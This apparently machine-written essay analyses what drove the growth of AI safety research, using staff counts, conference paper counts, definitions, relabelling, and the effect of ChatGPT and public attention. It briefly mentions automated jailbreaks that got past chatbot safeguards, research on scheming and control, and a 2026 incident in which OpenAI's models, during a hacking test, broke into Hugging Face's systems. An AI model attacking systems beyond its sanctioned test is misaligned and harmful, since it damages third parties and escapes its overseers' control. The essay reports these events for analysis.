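# Outside events and internal feedback in the growth of AI safety research

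## Why the cause of AI safety's growth matters

AI safety research is the study of how to keep advanced artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, whether because people misuse the systems or because the systems act against their makers' intentions. In the 2000s and 2010s it occupied a few small institutes. It now has its own training programmes, its own funders and dozens of organisations, and one count of staff runs from about 400 full-time equivalents in 2022 to about 1,100 in 2025. (A full-time equivalent, or FTE, is one person's full-time work; two half-time staff make one.)

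During those years, OpenAI released ChatGPT (in November 2022), later models improved in jumps, AI companies hired safety staff, and governments founded institutes to test the models. AI safety may have grown because AI as a whole did, or because the field is now large enough to recruit and train its own new researchers. Which explanation accounts for more of the growth matters because people choosing careers and donors choosing causes often treat a field's rapid growth as a sign that joining or funding it will accomplish a lot.

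### What the researchers do, and who pays them

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences and classified 2,182 as safety papers. Of these, 72% dealt with interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its failures) or alignment training (training a model to behave as its makers intend). Silva criticises the field for ignoring racial harm, and deliberately defines safety narrowly, as research on "aligning, interpreting, or securing highly capable systems" against misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. This excludes work on the reliability of ordinary AI systems. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, used a much broader definition in *Still a drop in the bucket* and counted about 45,000 safety-related articles between 2018 and 2023. ETO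 acknowledges that no authoritative definition exists.

Philanthropists, AI companies and governments pay for AI safety research. The philanthropic money is the easiest to trace. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) estimates that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave $409 million in 2025, though it describes its numbers as best guesses from public information. Coefficient Giving mainly spends the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The next largest donor that year, Longview Philanthropy, moved about $60 million. By comparison, *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that the world spent between $10 million and $50 million on reducing AI risk in 2020.

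Companies pay for their own safety teams and governments pay for public institutes, but some research funds draw on both. The UK's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a fund of over £27 million whose backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and private foundations. A single grant from it can reflect decisions by a company, a government and a donor, which makes it hard to attribute the resulting growth to any one of them.

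### Size, growth and returns

People who quote growth figures for AI safety tend to confuse three quantities that can change independently. The field's size is the number of people, dollars or papers in it at a given moment. Its growth rate is the percentage by which that number rises in a year, so going from 400 to 1,100 FTEs in three years is growth of roughly 40% a year. The return to one more researcher is the extra progress the field makes because that person joined. Counting is enough to find the size and growth rate, but estimating the return requires some measure of what researchers achieve, which is much harder to get.

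A field has increasing returns when each added researcher or dollar achieves more than the one before, and diminishing returns when each achieves less. Most people who advise on choosing causes expect diminishing returns. *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, by the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, gives the usual reason, which is that people take the best opportunities first and latecomers work on what is left. 80,000 Hours thinks returns might increase while a problem area is very small, though it is unsure even of that, and it considers increasing returns more likely within a single organisation than across a whole area.

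Donny Feng, in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, thinks the exceptions are much more common. Feng points to the upfront investment needed before anything works, skills that improve with practice, and network effects, in which each new participant makes the existing ones more useful. All of these could plausibly occur in safety research. For example, software for looking inside a model might take the first team a year of work and the tenth team an afternoon.

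The S-curve combines both possibilities, with returns to effort that start low, rise steeply, then flatten. *Concave and convex altruism*, another essay on the same forum, illustrates it with a gold deposit some way below the surface. Early digging yields almost nothing, later digging reaches the bulk of the gold, and after that each ounce takes more work than the last. Each additional miner adds more than the one before until a point partway up the steep stretch. Past that point each adds less, though still plenty for a while, and on the flat top another miner adds almost nothing.

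That curve plots achievement against effort, while a chart of a field's growth plots headcount against years. A field whose headcount is growing rapidly can be anywhere on the curve of returns, but the two curves are easy to confuse because both can be S-shaped.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, in work for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described a case in which a field grows exponentially while each added researcher contributes less. If total progress is k ln N, where N is the resources in the field and k is a constant, then each doubling of the field produces the same amount of progress, and one more researcher adds about k/N, which shrinks as N rises. If the field also grows exponentially, so that N = N₀e^(gt), where g is the growth rate and t is time, progress becomes k ln N₀ + kgt, which rises at a constant rate. On those assumptions, a researcher who joins at 1,100 FTEs adds 400/1,100,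 or about 36%, as much as one who joined at 400.

80,000 Hours considers logarithmic returns the most likely pattern for problem areas in general. AI safety may not follow this pattern, but the arithmetic shows that 40% annual growth is compatible with steeply diminishing returns.

A field could also stay small for years with its most productive period still ahead, if its donors always pick the option with the best immediate return. Such donors will never fund the projects described in *Concave and convex altruism*, which yield nothing until somebody has covered the start-up costs.

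Funders want to know where a field lies on the curve because it affects how they should give. When returns diminish, a donor should spread money around, giving each dollar to whichever cause currently offers the most. Small errors do little harm, and donors hardly need to talk to one another. When returns increase, the same essay recommends funding a few projects heavily and the rest not at all. Donors also need to coordinate, because ten donors who can each afford a tenth of what a project needs will achieve something only if they all pick the same project.

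The cause of growth also matters to someone choosing a career. 80,000 Hours scores problems partly by how many people already work on them, and a field that grows from 100 full-time staff to 1,000 drops two points on its scale, which cuts the estimated value of joining tenfold, other things equal. If the field were on the early part of an S-curve, the same growth would be a reason to join. Money and people may also be at different points on the curve. Feng suggests that AI safety may be shorter of qualified researchers than of capital, in which case one more researcher could add a great deal while one more dollar adds little.

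### Why fast growth can mislead

A field on the early, steep part of its returns curve ought to grow quickly, because striking early results attract talent and money. But many other things also make a field grow quickly, so fast growth alone doesn't show that returns are high.

Suppose a town goes from five restaurants to twenty in three years. One possible cause is a new factory on the outskirts, with two thousand workers who want lunch. The factory is an outside driver, meaning a cause of growth that arises outside the thing that grows. Another possible cause is internal feedback, meaning growth that comes from the size the thing has already reached. In that case, the first few good restaurants drew diners from neighbouring towns, the diners drew more restaurants, and those drew more diners. The yearly restaurant counts could be identical in both cases. Someone planning to open a twenty-first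 restaurant needs to know which case it is, because demand that depends on the factory could fall if the factory closes.

That person also needs to know whether the twenty-first restaurant would do better business than the twentieth or just take a share of the same lunch trade, and can't learn this from either story. If the factory brought all fifteen newcomers at once, their arrival shows that there was money to be made from lunch, but not that any of them made the next one more profitable.

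For AI safety, outside drivers would include a new model, a surge of public attention or a government budget. Internal feedback would be existing researchers training, hiring or attracting new ones.

A bad restaurant eventually loses its customers and closes, but safety organisations mostly lack that check. Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with experienced safety researchers, argued in *AI safety undervalues founders* that the field should give more status to people who start organisations. One reader replied that ordinary startups learn from the market, whereas safety nonprofits are guided by funders, AI companies and local prestige. If that is right, growth is weaker evidence of returns in AI safety than in most industries, because an organisation can expand for years on its funders' approval even if its research achieves little.

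Funders may also spend more for reasons unrelated to increasing returns. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that its commitments to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding are on track to pass $1 billion in 2026, up from $351 million in 2025. It says the increase is urgent because transformative AI may arrive soon and the world isn't ready. A funder who believes that should spend more even if each extra dollar buys less than the last. The money will very likely make the field grow, but an observer could infer almost nothing from that growth about whether returns are increasing or diminishing.

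Another problem is confounders, third factors that move two quantities together and so make one look like the cause of the other. Better AI models are an obvious candidate. They attract people to safety research, and they probably also make each researcher more productive, since someone with a capable model to experiment on can test ideas that earlier researchers could only theorise about. Output per person would then rise alongside headcount, which would look like increasing returns even though the added researchers had not caused the rise.

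Feng places solar power at the start of its growth phase, citing record renewable investment of $386 billion in the first half of 2025, strong interest from governments and investors, and solar's share of only about 7% of the world's electricity. The investment and interest are weak evidence of increasing returns, because a subsidy would produce them too. Feng also says that extra investment speeds up the fall in solar's cost, which is better evidence because it concerns how one unit of investment affects the next. The case for increasing returns in AI safety needs similar evidence about how additional work affects the work that follows.

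### Readings of the rise

The simplest explanation is that outside demand caused the growth. Capable models and the fame of ChatGPT alarmed people. Companies and governments responded with jobs and funding, and researchers took the jobs. In that case, growth should slow if the influence of these events fades.

A more hopeful reading is that growth in the field now leads to more growth. Kidd argues that good founders and trainers have "multiplier effects" on recruitment, and that the field needs these effects to grow ten- to a hundredfold in eight years. On this view, growth should continue for some time after outside support declines.

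Part of the rise may be relabelling, where authors start describing existing work as AI safety, or analysts start counting it, and the total goes up without any new effort. The totals depend on who is counting. Under Silva's narrow definition, safety papers went from 160 in 2023 to 1,282 in 2025, an eightfold rise in two years. *Brainrot* (2026), a paper on addiction and deskilling as AI risks, counts more broadly over an overlapping set of conferences and reports a rise from about 600 papers in 2022 to just over 2,000 in 2025, a little more than threefold in three years. The difference in growth doesn't prove relabelling, since a narrow core could really have grown faster than the work around it.

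These explanations can all be partly true. An outside event can prompt the first work in AI safety, and that work can then attract researchers from other fields, while some researchers relabel existing work as safety.

Internal feedback and increasing returns are easy to confuse, and the word "multiplier" covers both. Internal feedback means that more researchers this year bring in more researchers next year, while increasing returns means that the field gets more done per researcher as it grows. A training programme whose every graduate recruits two more people has strong feedback, but its returns fall if each intake works on easier and less useful problems than the one before. One of Kidd's critics makes roughly this complaint, that multipliers are easy to overestimate because the people they bring in move away from the hard problems.

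The two claims also need different evidence. Testing for internal feedback would mean tracing where newcomers came from, or watching how many people join when outside support stops. Testing for increasing returns would mean comparing what an added researcher achieved when the field was small with what one achieves now, and allowing for the better models that researchers now have to work with.

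## The growth record, and how much of it is relabelling

Four counts of the growth of AI safety give very different rates. In the broadest, output rose by about a third each year, while in the narrowest it more than doubled each year. The counts measure different things, from staff at organisations to articles of every kind, and each analyst defines the field differently. The definition matters because part of the rise may be existing work relabelled as AI safety.

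### Counting people

The staff figures of 400 and 1,100 FTEs come from Stephen McAleese's *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022) and *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). For the later count, he searched for organisations with Google and Gemini Deep Research, an AI tool that searches the web, and then went through their websites. He estimated each organisation's full-time staff from team pages, LinkedIn and published work, and described the results as intuitive guesses. He estimated 604 people in technical research and 500 in non-technical work, which covers policy, governance and advocacy. His 2022 estimates for the two groups were about 300 and 100.

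McAleese also fitted a curve to his estimates for every year from 2010 to 2025, which gives 21% annual growth for technical staff. Growth calculated from the endpoints alone is faster. Technical staff grew from 300 to 600 in three years, or 26% a year. Non-technical staff grew from 100 to 500 in three years, or 71% a year, compared with roughly 30% on his fitted line.

Part of the gap arises because the curve includes the slow growth of the 2010s. Another part comes from a shortcut in the model, which gives every organisation its 2025 headcount from the day it opened, so Google DeepMind has 30 safety staff in 2010. One reader who remembered the field in 2015 guessed that at most 30 people worked in it then. The model has about 50, and McAleese agreed that this was too high. Overcounting the early years makes growth look slower. In 2022 McAleese had assumed that each organisation grew steadily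 from zero, which gave growth of 28% a year.

A worse problem is that the endpoints come from two different lists. The technical list grew from 22 entries in 2022 to 70 in 2025, but some of the additions already existed in 2022. Stanford's Center for AI Safety, for example, dates from 2018 but appears only on the later list. The organisations on the 2025 list that existed by the end of 2022 add up to 386 technical staff, and growth from 386 to 604 is only 16% a year. That rate is probably too low, because the 386 counts the 2025 staff of Anthropic and others as if they had already worked there in 2022. McAleese's unrounded figures, 277 and 604, give 30% a year. The real rate for technical staff probably lies between the two.

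The non-technical figures depend even more on which organisations are listed. McAleese's itemised tables go from 86 people to 489, a gain of 403. Organisations that opened after 2022 account for 195 of the gain. Another 128 people work at organisations that existed by the end of 2022 but were missing from his earlier list, among them the Ada Lovelace Institute and AI Now, which study the effects of AI on society. So up to a third of the apparent growth in non-technical work may come from his counting more widely.

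The 2022 baseline is also uncertain. McAleese gave a range of 99 to 558 for technical researchers. Growth to 604 would be 83% a year from the low end and 3% a year from the high end. The range overstates the uncertainty, because he added up the lowest and highest plausible sizes of every organisation, and those estimates are unlikely all to be wrong in the same direction. Even so, a growth rate based on this baseline should have only one significant figure.

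Readers who worked at the listed organisations found both undercounts and overcounts. A researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI objected that McAleese had counted people at safety organisations, which left out academics who do the same research without calling it safety. McAleese accepted this point. The researcher also said that many Chinese groups were missing, including some that brand themselves as safety groups, and estimated that the Berkeley centre had about 18 technical FTEs, compared with McAleese's 10. A staff member at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence thought that perhaps only a quarter of the 25 people listed there worked on the risks of advanced AI. Another reader noticed that each revision had raised the figures for past years, and suggested that the true total might be one and a half to two times the published one.

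An undercount distorts a growth rate only if the proportion missed changes over time. That would happen if academics moved into safety faster than organisations hired, and the conference record suggests that they did.

### Counting conference papers

*How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, covers all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 by the three main machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS). A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, used each paper's title and abstract to put it in one of four classes: AI safety, reliability and explainability, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. It classed 9 of the 2,701 papers from 2019 (0.3%) as AI safety, and 999 of the 11,979 from 2026 (8.3%).

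The 2026 figure of 999 papers covers two conferences and leaves out NeurIPS, which meets at the end of the year, so the full-year total should be much higher. The share should change less, because the three conferences have had similar shares so far.

The conferences more than quadrupled in size over those years, but that explains little of the growth in safety papers. If safety papers had kept their 2019 share, there would have been about 40 in 2026. The sharpest rise came between 2023 and 2024, when safety papers went from 101 to 370 while total accepted papers grew by about a third.

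Silva covers a wider set of conferences, adding AAAI (a general AI conference), three on language processing and three on ethics. Safety papers at the ten conferences rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of all papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). Silva sorted the papers in two stages. First, a model screened every abstract and kept doubtful cases, which left 3,172 candidates. Then a model with much longer instructions scored how central safety was to each candidate and discarded those that mentioned it only in passing, which left the published total of 2,182. Like the LessWrong count, Silva's excludes workshops, preprints and company reports, where a large part of safety research appears.

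In both counts, safety made up 1.5% of accepted papers in 2023, about 4% in 2024 and a little over 6% in 2025. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks because ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS supplied about three-fifths of Silva's papers for 2025, both projects used models from the same company, and their four classes have almost the same names. A mistake in this way of dividing up the field would affect both counts.

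### The broad count

ETO trained a machine-learning model to identify AI safety articles in its Merged Academic Corpus, a database of hundreds of millions of publications. The definition covers anything people commonly link to AI safety or security, and ETO warns that the model sometimes includes articles that don't belong. By this count, the number of safety articles rose 312% between 2018 and 2023, or about 33% a year.

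Safety still made up only about 2% of AI research. ETO's previous edition, *The state of global AI safety research*, gave the same share for 2017 to 2022. So safety, as ETO defines it, grew roughly as fast as AI research as a whole, although rounding to a whole per cent could hide a modest gain in share. That edition's list of prominent clusters includes algorithmic fairness, gender bias, explainable machine learning and data poisoning (corrupting the data from which a model learns). Silva would put most of that work outside safety.

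In 2026, ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* moved the window forward to 2019–2024. ETO's new country tables list 11,829 safety articles with an American author, 21% of the world total, which implies about 56,000 articles worldwide. The number with an American author rose by 66% over the period, against 365% for China and 1,481% for India. China's faster growth lends some support to the complaint that McAleese's list is short of Chinese groups. Over the same years, the LessWrong count of safety papers rose from 9 to 370.

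| Count | What it covers | Start | End | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McAleese | Staff at safety organisations | 400 (2022) | 1,100 (2025) | 40% |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety* | Papers at three conferences, narrow definition | 26 (2020) | 744 (2025) | 96% |
| Silva | Papers at ten conferences, narrow definition | 34 (2020) | 1,282 (2025) | 107% |
| ETO | English-language articles, broad definition | 2018 | 4.1 times the 2018 output (2023) | 33% |

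The paper counts grow faster the more narrowly the analyst defines safety, and relabelling is one possible reason.

### The case that much of the rise is relabelling

Silva's safety total rose by 420 from 2023 to 2024. The ten conferences accepted 14,513 papers in 2024, so relabelling would account for the entire increase if fewer than 3% of those papers came from existing lines of research recast as safety.

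Plenty of existing research was close enough to be relabelled as AI safety. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of the academic literature, reports growth in publications since 2016, and prominent words in their titles and abstracts include "robust", "control", "agent" and "explore". This is largely the vocabulary of safe reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error without letting it do damage as it learns. Researchers had also worked for years on robustness, or how well a model handles strange or hostile inputs, and on explaining a model's individual decisions.

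The timing also fits relabelling. Safety papers at Silva's conferences rose 3.6-fold in the year to 2024, while technical staff at safety organisations grew by perhaps 16% to 30% a year. New recruits to those organisations can't have written most of the additional papers, which came mainly from researchers elsewhere in machine learning. Only 150 of the 954 safety papers from 2026 in the LessWrong count are linked to a dedicated safety organisation, training programme or funder on its list. A researcher who is already publishing can enter safety by taking up a new problem or, with much less work, by rewriting the opening of an abstract.

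Some authors claim more for safety than their evidence supports. *Frontier Lag* (2026) describes a 2024 audit in which Ren and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety compared claims about AI safety with the evidence behind them and called the inflated claims "safetywashing". The audit covered benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to score models, so it doesn't show how many papers are in the conference counts because of inflated claims. It does show that the safety label is attractive enough for people to use it too loosely.

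The rules for sorting papers can also move work into safety even when authors don't exaggerate. Silva's rules put a paper on tricking a narrow image classifier under reliability and a paper on tricking a chatbot under safety. A researcher who attacked image classifiers in 2021 and had switched to chatbots by 2025 would therefore move from reliability into safety while doing the same kind of work. Many researchers made a similar switch as language models came to dominate the field. ETO counts more than 130,000 English-language articles on large language models between 2019 and 2024, with growth of 886%.

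In Silva's breakdown, attacks, defences, alignment training and evaluations together rose from about 6 papers in 2020 (18% of safety papers) to about 770 in 2025 (60%). Relabelling could therefore affect roughly three-fifths of the growth.

A researcher who switches from image classifiers to chatbots is a borderline case. The new paper is new work and may well make chatbots harder to misuse, but it doesn't add to machine learning research as a whole, because the same person would otherwise have published on image classifiers. The switch is closer to migration than to relabelling, and it counts as real growth in safety research.

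### Whether the classifiers saw through labels

Defenders of the paper counts can reply that the classifiers sort papers by subject, regardless of the terms their authors use. Silva chose a language model over a keyword search for this reason, since "alignment" in an abstract may refer to human values or to lining up two images.

Comparing two studies of much the same conferences shows how much the method matters. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, started from 102,329 papers and kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, which they had compiled by hand. A language model then filtered the matches, leaving 6,442 papers on safety or ethics. The study based its idea of safety on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 research agenda that includes robustness and safe exploration.

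Silva then looked up 1,882 of the papers that Roytburg and Miller had classed as safety. The narrower screen classed only 27.3% of them as safety, 31.0% as reliability, 32.1% as general machine learning and the rest as ethics. Some of the general machine learning papers use safety words in a different sense, such as "conservative" for a cautious way of estimating rewards. For ethics papers, by contrast, the two studies agreed on 81.1%.

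This is good evidence that safety-sounding vocabulary is not enough to get a paper into Silva's count. It also answers the simplest version of the relabelling argument, that analysts inflate growth by including old robustness work. Including that work raises the early counts too. In the LessWrong count, robustness against attack was the largest safety topic from 2020 to 2022, when the three conferences had only 105 safety papers between them. Without it, the early total would shrink by a larger proportion than the recent total, and growth would look steeper. Relabelling raises the growth rate only if similar work was excluded in 2020 but included in 2025.

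Relabelling can't explain the growth of topics that barely existed before. Papers on scheming (a model hiding its aims from its developers), monitoring and tests for dangerous capabilities were almost absent from the three conferences before 2023, but together they make up 142 of the 2,328 safety papers in the LessWrong count, or about 6%. Interpretability is a much larger category, and related research predates it. Silva's 2025 total includes about 420 interpretability papers, up from about 19 in 2020, and the rules admit any paper that yields general insight into how models work, even if it studies a toy model. Silva's screen split the 344 papers that Roytburg and Miller had labelled as explainability, putting 19.2% in safety and 44.5% in reliability.

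A better test would check researchers' earlier papers to see whether they had changed their subject or just their vocabulary. None of the four counts does this. Roytburg and Miller come nearest, because they recorded authors. Of the 9,634 people whose papers in their collection all fell under safety, only 1,233 had more than one paper there. If most of the field were robustness specialists with a new vocabulary, one would expect more repeat authors, since the broad definition would have caught their older papers too. This evidence is weak, however, because students often co-author one paper and leave, and some of the single papers are probably keyword-filter errors.

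Silva checked the classifier by having a second model from a different developer, Gemma 4, sort a sample of the same abstracts. Weighted to the whole collection, the two models agreed in 98% of cases on whether to keep a paper for safety or ethics. Their Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.89. They agreed in 85% of cases on whether the concern was central to a paper or a side note, but kappa was only 0.46. Kappa falls when one answer is much more common than the other, as it was here, and a measure that allows for this (Gwet's AC1) gave 0.79. Silva still calls this the weakest label in the study. The LessWrong post includes no agreement figures, but it does include the classification instructions and the model's reasoning for every paper.

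One of the study's authors then reviewed 131 cases in which the two models disagreed and sided with the original labels in 96 of them, or 73%. The author backed the original label in 29 of 34 cases about whether a concern was central, but in only 12 of 30 cases about whether to keep a paper at all. In the other 18, the author judged that the screen had kept a paper it should have dropped.

The centrality label affects the growth figure more than Silva acknowledges. Silva reports that the final series runs about 1.5 to 2 percentage points below the screened one in every year, and argues from this steady gap that a lenient screen didn't create the trend. But a steady gap changes a small share proportionally much more than a large one. Adding 1.5 points back raises the 2020 share from 0.5% to 2% and the 2025 share from 6.4% to about 8%. The share of papers that passed the screen therefore rose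 about fourfold, while the final series rose thirteenfold. The difference arises because only about a quarter of the screened papers counted as centrally about safety in 2020, compared with about four-fifths in 2025.

That change could mean two things. The screen may let in a similar proportion of irrelevant papers every year, in which case the second stage removes them and the thirteenfold figure is about right. Or authors who mentioned safety in passing in 2020 may have learned to present it as their main purpose by 2025, which would be relabelling.

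The human check favours the first explanation, because all the screen's mistakes were of the kind the second stage is meant to remove. It can't rule out the second, because the author who did the checking saw only titles and abstracts, as the models did, and an abstract that oversells its relevance to safety would have misled them all. Even if overselling explained the whole difference, the share of papers on safety would still have quadrupled in five years.

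## Capability jumps and public attention as causes of growth

The number of papers rose most steeply in the two years after OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the release is an obvious possible cause. It could have caused the rise in two ways. A new kind of model gives researchers something new to study, whether or not the public notices it. News about AI can also worry people enough to change careers, even when no company has released anything that month. New things to study should mainly lead to papers by people who already work in machine learning, while public attention should mainly lead to job applications, many from people outside the field.

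### New models as things to study

Research on talking chatbots out of their safety rules could begin only after companies had built chatbots with such rules. In 2023 a team that included the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, automated the search for such attacks and got past the safeguards of the leading models GPT-4, Claude, Bard and Llama 2. In *AISN #28* (2023), a review of its year, the Center claims that this work "created the field of automatic adversarial attacks for LLMs" (large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots). That is a generous description of its own research, but hundreds of similar papers did follow.

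Silva counts 422 papers on red-teaming, 398 on alignment training and 124 on safeguards (the filters and other defences that companies put around a model) between 2020 and 2025. Together these make up 43% of all safety papers from the period, and Silva links the growth of all three to the deployment of chat models.

Agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how goal-directed systems behave, can be studied without chatbots. It had about six papers in 2020 and eight in 2025, while the field grew 38-fold, so its share of safety papers fell from 17.6% to 0.6%. Theorists often publish on forums rather than at conferences, so the comparison isn't quite fair, but general worry about AI alone can't easily explain the difference, because it should have increased work on this topic too.

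Researchers also need access to the models. A public chatbot is enough for simple red-teaming. An API, which lets a program send queries to a model, makes it practical to run thousands of tests. Open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters, let researchers look inside a model or retrain it, which interpretability and alignment training usually require. Between late 2022 and mid-2023, researchers gained all three kinds of access to capable chat models.

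Some figures from 2023 suggest that lack of access had been holding people back. A NeurIPS competition that the Center helped to host added a track on red-teaming language models and attracted more than 125 teams and 3,400 submissions. The Center also opened a free computing cluster to safety researchers in February, and by November it had about 200 users. In a user survey, 70% of the labs that responded said their project would have been impossible at its current scale without the cluster. People who receive free computing have reason to praise it, so the true figure is probably lower. Still, the survey suggests that many researchers wanted to do this work before they had the means.

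GPT-3 offers a rough comparison. It was a jump in capability without wide access, and it had a small effect on the number of safety papers. When OpenAI announced it in 2020, it was far more capable than earlier language models, but at first only approved users could access it. It also just continued the text a user gave it, so it had no trained refusals to attack. Silva's totals imply 126 safety papers for 2021 and 2022 combined, or 0.7% of accepted papers, compared with 0.5% in 2020.

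The newest topics still account for few papers. Silva found 28, or 1.3% of the total: 14 on scheming and deception, 11 on tests for dangerous capabilities, two on control (keeping a model in check even if it is working against its developers) and one on biological risks. The count that covers only the three main machine-learning conferences includes more papers on these topics, but it uses different categories and continues into 2026.

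Limited access may also explain the small numbers. Testing for dangerous capabilities often requires a company's latest model with its safeguards removed, which outsiders rarely get, and the results tend to appear in company reports that Silva's data leave out. This explanation is a little too convenient, because the access theory then accounts for both the topics that grew and those that didn't. Either way, Silva's data show no sign that researchers flocked to the most alarming subjects.

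A new model could also raise the number of papers by helping researchers write them. Contaldi (2026) used an AI agent to analyse submissions to the preprint server arXiv and found that they suddenly accelerated between December 2025 and February 2026, after companies released models that can work alone for long periods. Submissions in mathematics doubled within a year. But the AI categories showed no such acceleration, so AI-written papers are unlikely to explain much of the growth in AI safety research so far.

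### The delay between a model and a paper

A conference paper on a new model usually appears about a year after the model's release, sometimes later. Researchers need a few months to run experiments and write them up, and may then have to wait for the next deadline. The main conferences take place roughly six months or more after their deadlines.

Most 2023 conferences had submission deadlines too early for their papers to show an effect from ChatGPT. AAAI and ICLR closed submissions in August and September 2022, before ChatGPT was public. ICML and ACL, a leading language-processing conference, closed theirs in January 2023, less than two months after ChatGPT's release. These four conferences accounted for 58% of Silva's papers for 2023. Of the large conferences that year, only NeurIPS and EMNLP, another language-processing conference, left much time for work on ChatGPT, with deadlines in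 May and June.

The 2024 machine-learning and language conferences, by contrast, all had deadlines in August 2023 or later. If chatbots caused the growth, the number of safety papers should have risen modestly in 2023 and sharply in 2024. It did, reaching 160 in 2023 and 580 in 2024.

The 2023 figure probably mixes two quite different groups of conferences. If safety's share at the four early conferences was still 0.7%, as in 2021 and 2022, they would account for about 45 of the 160 safety papers, and the share at the remaining conferences would be about 2.5%. The share would then have risen from 0.7% to 2.5% to 4.0% to 6.4%, a smoother climb than the yearly totals suggest, starting when the first papers on ChatGPT could have appeared. A breakdown by conference could test the assumption about the early conferences. If safety's share had already jumped at ICLR 2023, where papers were submitted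 before ChatGPT came out, something else must have started the rise.

Preprints, which researchers can post as soon as they finish writing, seem to have reacted faster. According to *LLLMs* (2025), a survey of research on the weaknesses of language models, the number of papers began to rise sharply in early 2023, about a year before the jump at Silva's conferences. The survey covers ACL papers as well as preprints, and much of the research concerns faulty reasoning and other problems outside safety. It suggests that ChatGPT and models released in the following months, including GPT-4, probably contributed to the rise.

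AI research as a whole was shifting toward language models at the same time. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026), an analysis of papers at five conferences, found that language models went from almost no papers to the largest single topic within three years and overtook reinforcement learning during 2024. Some of the growth in AI safety research may therefore be a by-product of that wider shift.

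Timing can't separate the effects of new models from those of public attention, because the two arrived together. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, and the first of that year's two famous open letters about AI risk followed about a week later. Any paper late enough to reflect one could also reflect the other.

### From headlines to jobs

Public attention increases the number of safety researchers only if people who read a news story become curious enough to take a course or read the research, and then apply for a fellowship or job. An organisation also has to have a place to offer them.

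AI risk received extensive news coverage in 2023. In March, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4. In May, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The *New York Times* put the statement on its front page, the British prime minister responded to it, and the president of the European Commission quoted it in full in a major speech. The Center for AI Safety lists these reactions in its review as evidence of its success, but they are easy to verify.

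The front page of the *New York Times* reaches millions of people, but far fewer went on to study the subject. The Center is one of the field's best-known organisations, and by the end of 2023 its two newsletters had more than 7,500 subscribers, about 300 researchers had attended each of the safety socials it helped run at two major conferences, and its online course had taken about 100 people. These figures don't follow the same people from one stage to the next, and without figures from before the letters it's impossible to tell how many came because of the news.

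Public enthusiasm doesn't seem to have lasted, either. PauseAI, an international group founded in 2023 to campaign for a pause in the development of the most powerful models, drew only a few dozen people to a protest in the summer of 2025, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*. Yet Silva's count of safety papers more than doubled that year. Turnout at one protest is a crude measure of public interest, but the contrast suggests that the research had stopped depending on that interest, if it ever did.

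The best evidence that attention brings in applicants comes from interviews. *New talent is coming to AI safety* reports interviews with 18 experienced professionals trying to enter the field and seven people who lead or recruit for its organisations. The professionals had an average of 15 years' experience in areas such as law, government and technology, and at least three had left stable, well-paid jobs. Five interviewees said that public discussion of AI risk had reached people well beyond the existing community just as upheaval in government, charities and big technology companies put experienced workers on the job market.

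The job losses are also an outside driver, separate from attention to AI. Someone who reads about AI risk after losing a government job might have read the same articles a year earlier and done nothing. The sample of interviewees is also skewed, since most of the professionals had responded to an earlier article by the same authors and were already interested in AI safety.

The last step in this chain, from more applicants to more researchers, is the weakest. One organisation received 670 applications for a single post, and a hiring manager said that at least 20 candidates in each round looked qualified to advance immediately. Even so, interviewees said that positions stay open for months. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* mentions that a few fellowships receive thousands of applications for each cohort. Doubling the number of applicants for one job still fills only one job. It might improve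 the quality of the person hired, but probably not by much when there are already 20 strong candidates.

MATS Research's *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital*, based on interviews with 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, concludes that organisations are extremely selective because they lack senior researchers who can supervise juniors. If that's correct, news coverage now increases the number of rejections more than the number of researchers. It could still lead to growth by persuading companies, governments and donors to pay for more senior posts.

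### The incidents of 2026

The events of 2026 are a test of how public attention affects a field that is much larger than it was in 2023. On 16 July, Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data, disclosed that an autonomous AI system had broken into its infrastructure. A few days later, OpenAI admitted that its own models had carried out the attack during an internal test of their hacking skills (Hendrix, 2026, *How the OpenAI-Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI Governance*).

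A staff letter called "Pacing the Frontier" followed on 28 July, asking the US government to support international work on the technical and political tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. InfoCity's *Сотрудники ИИ-компаний просят власти США замедлить развитие отрасли* (2026), a Russian news report, reports more than 1,100 signatories, including the head of Anthropic and OpenAI's head of research. The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* gives 1,300 and accuses safety groups of exploiting the incident. The letter shows how much the incident alarmed people inside the industry, but the signatories already worked for AI companies, so it would add to safety research only if some of them changed what they work on.

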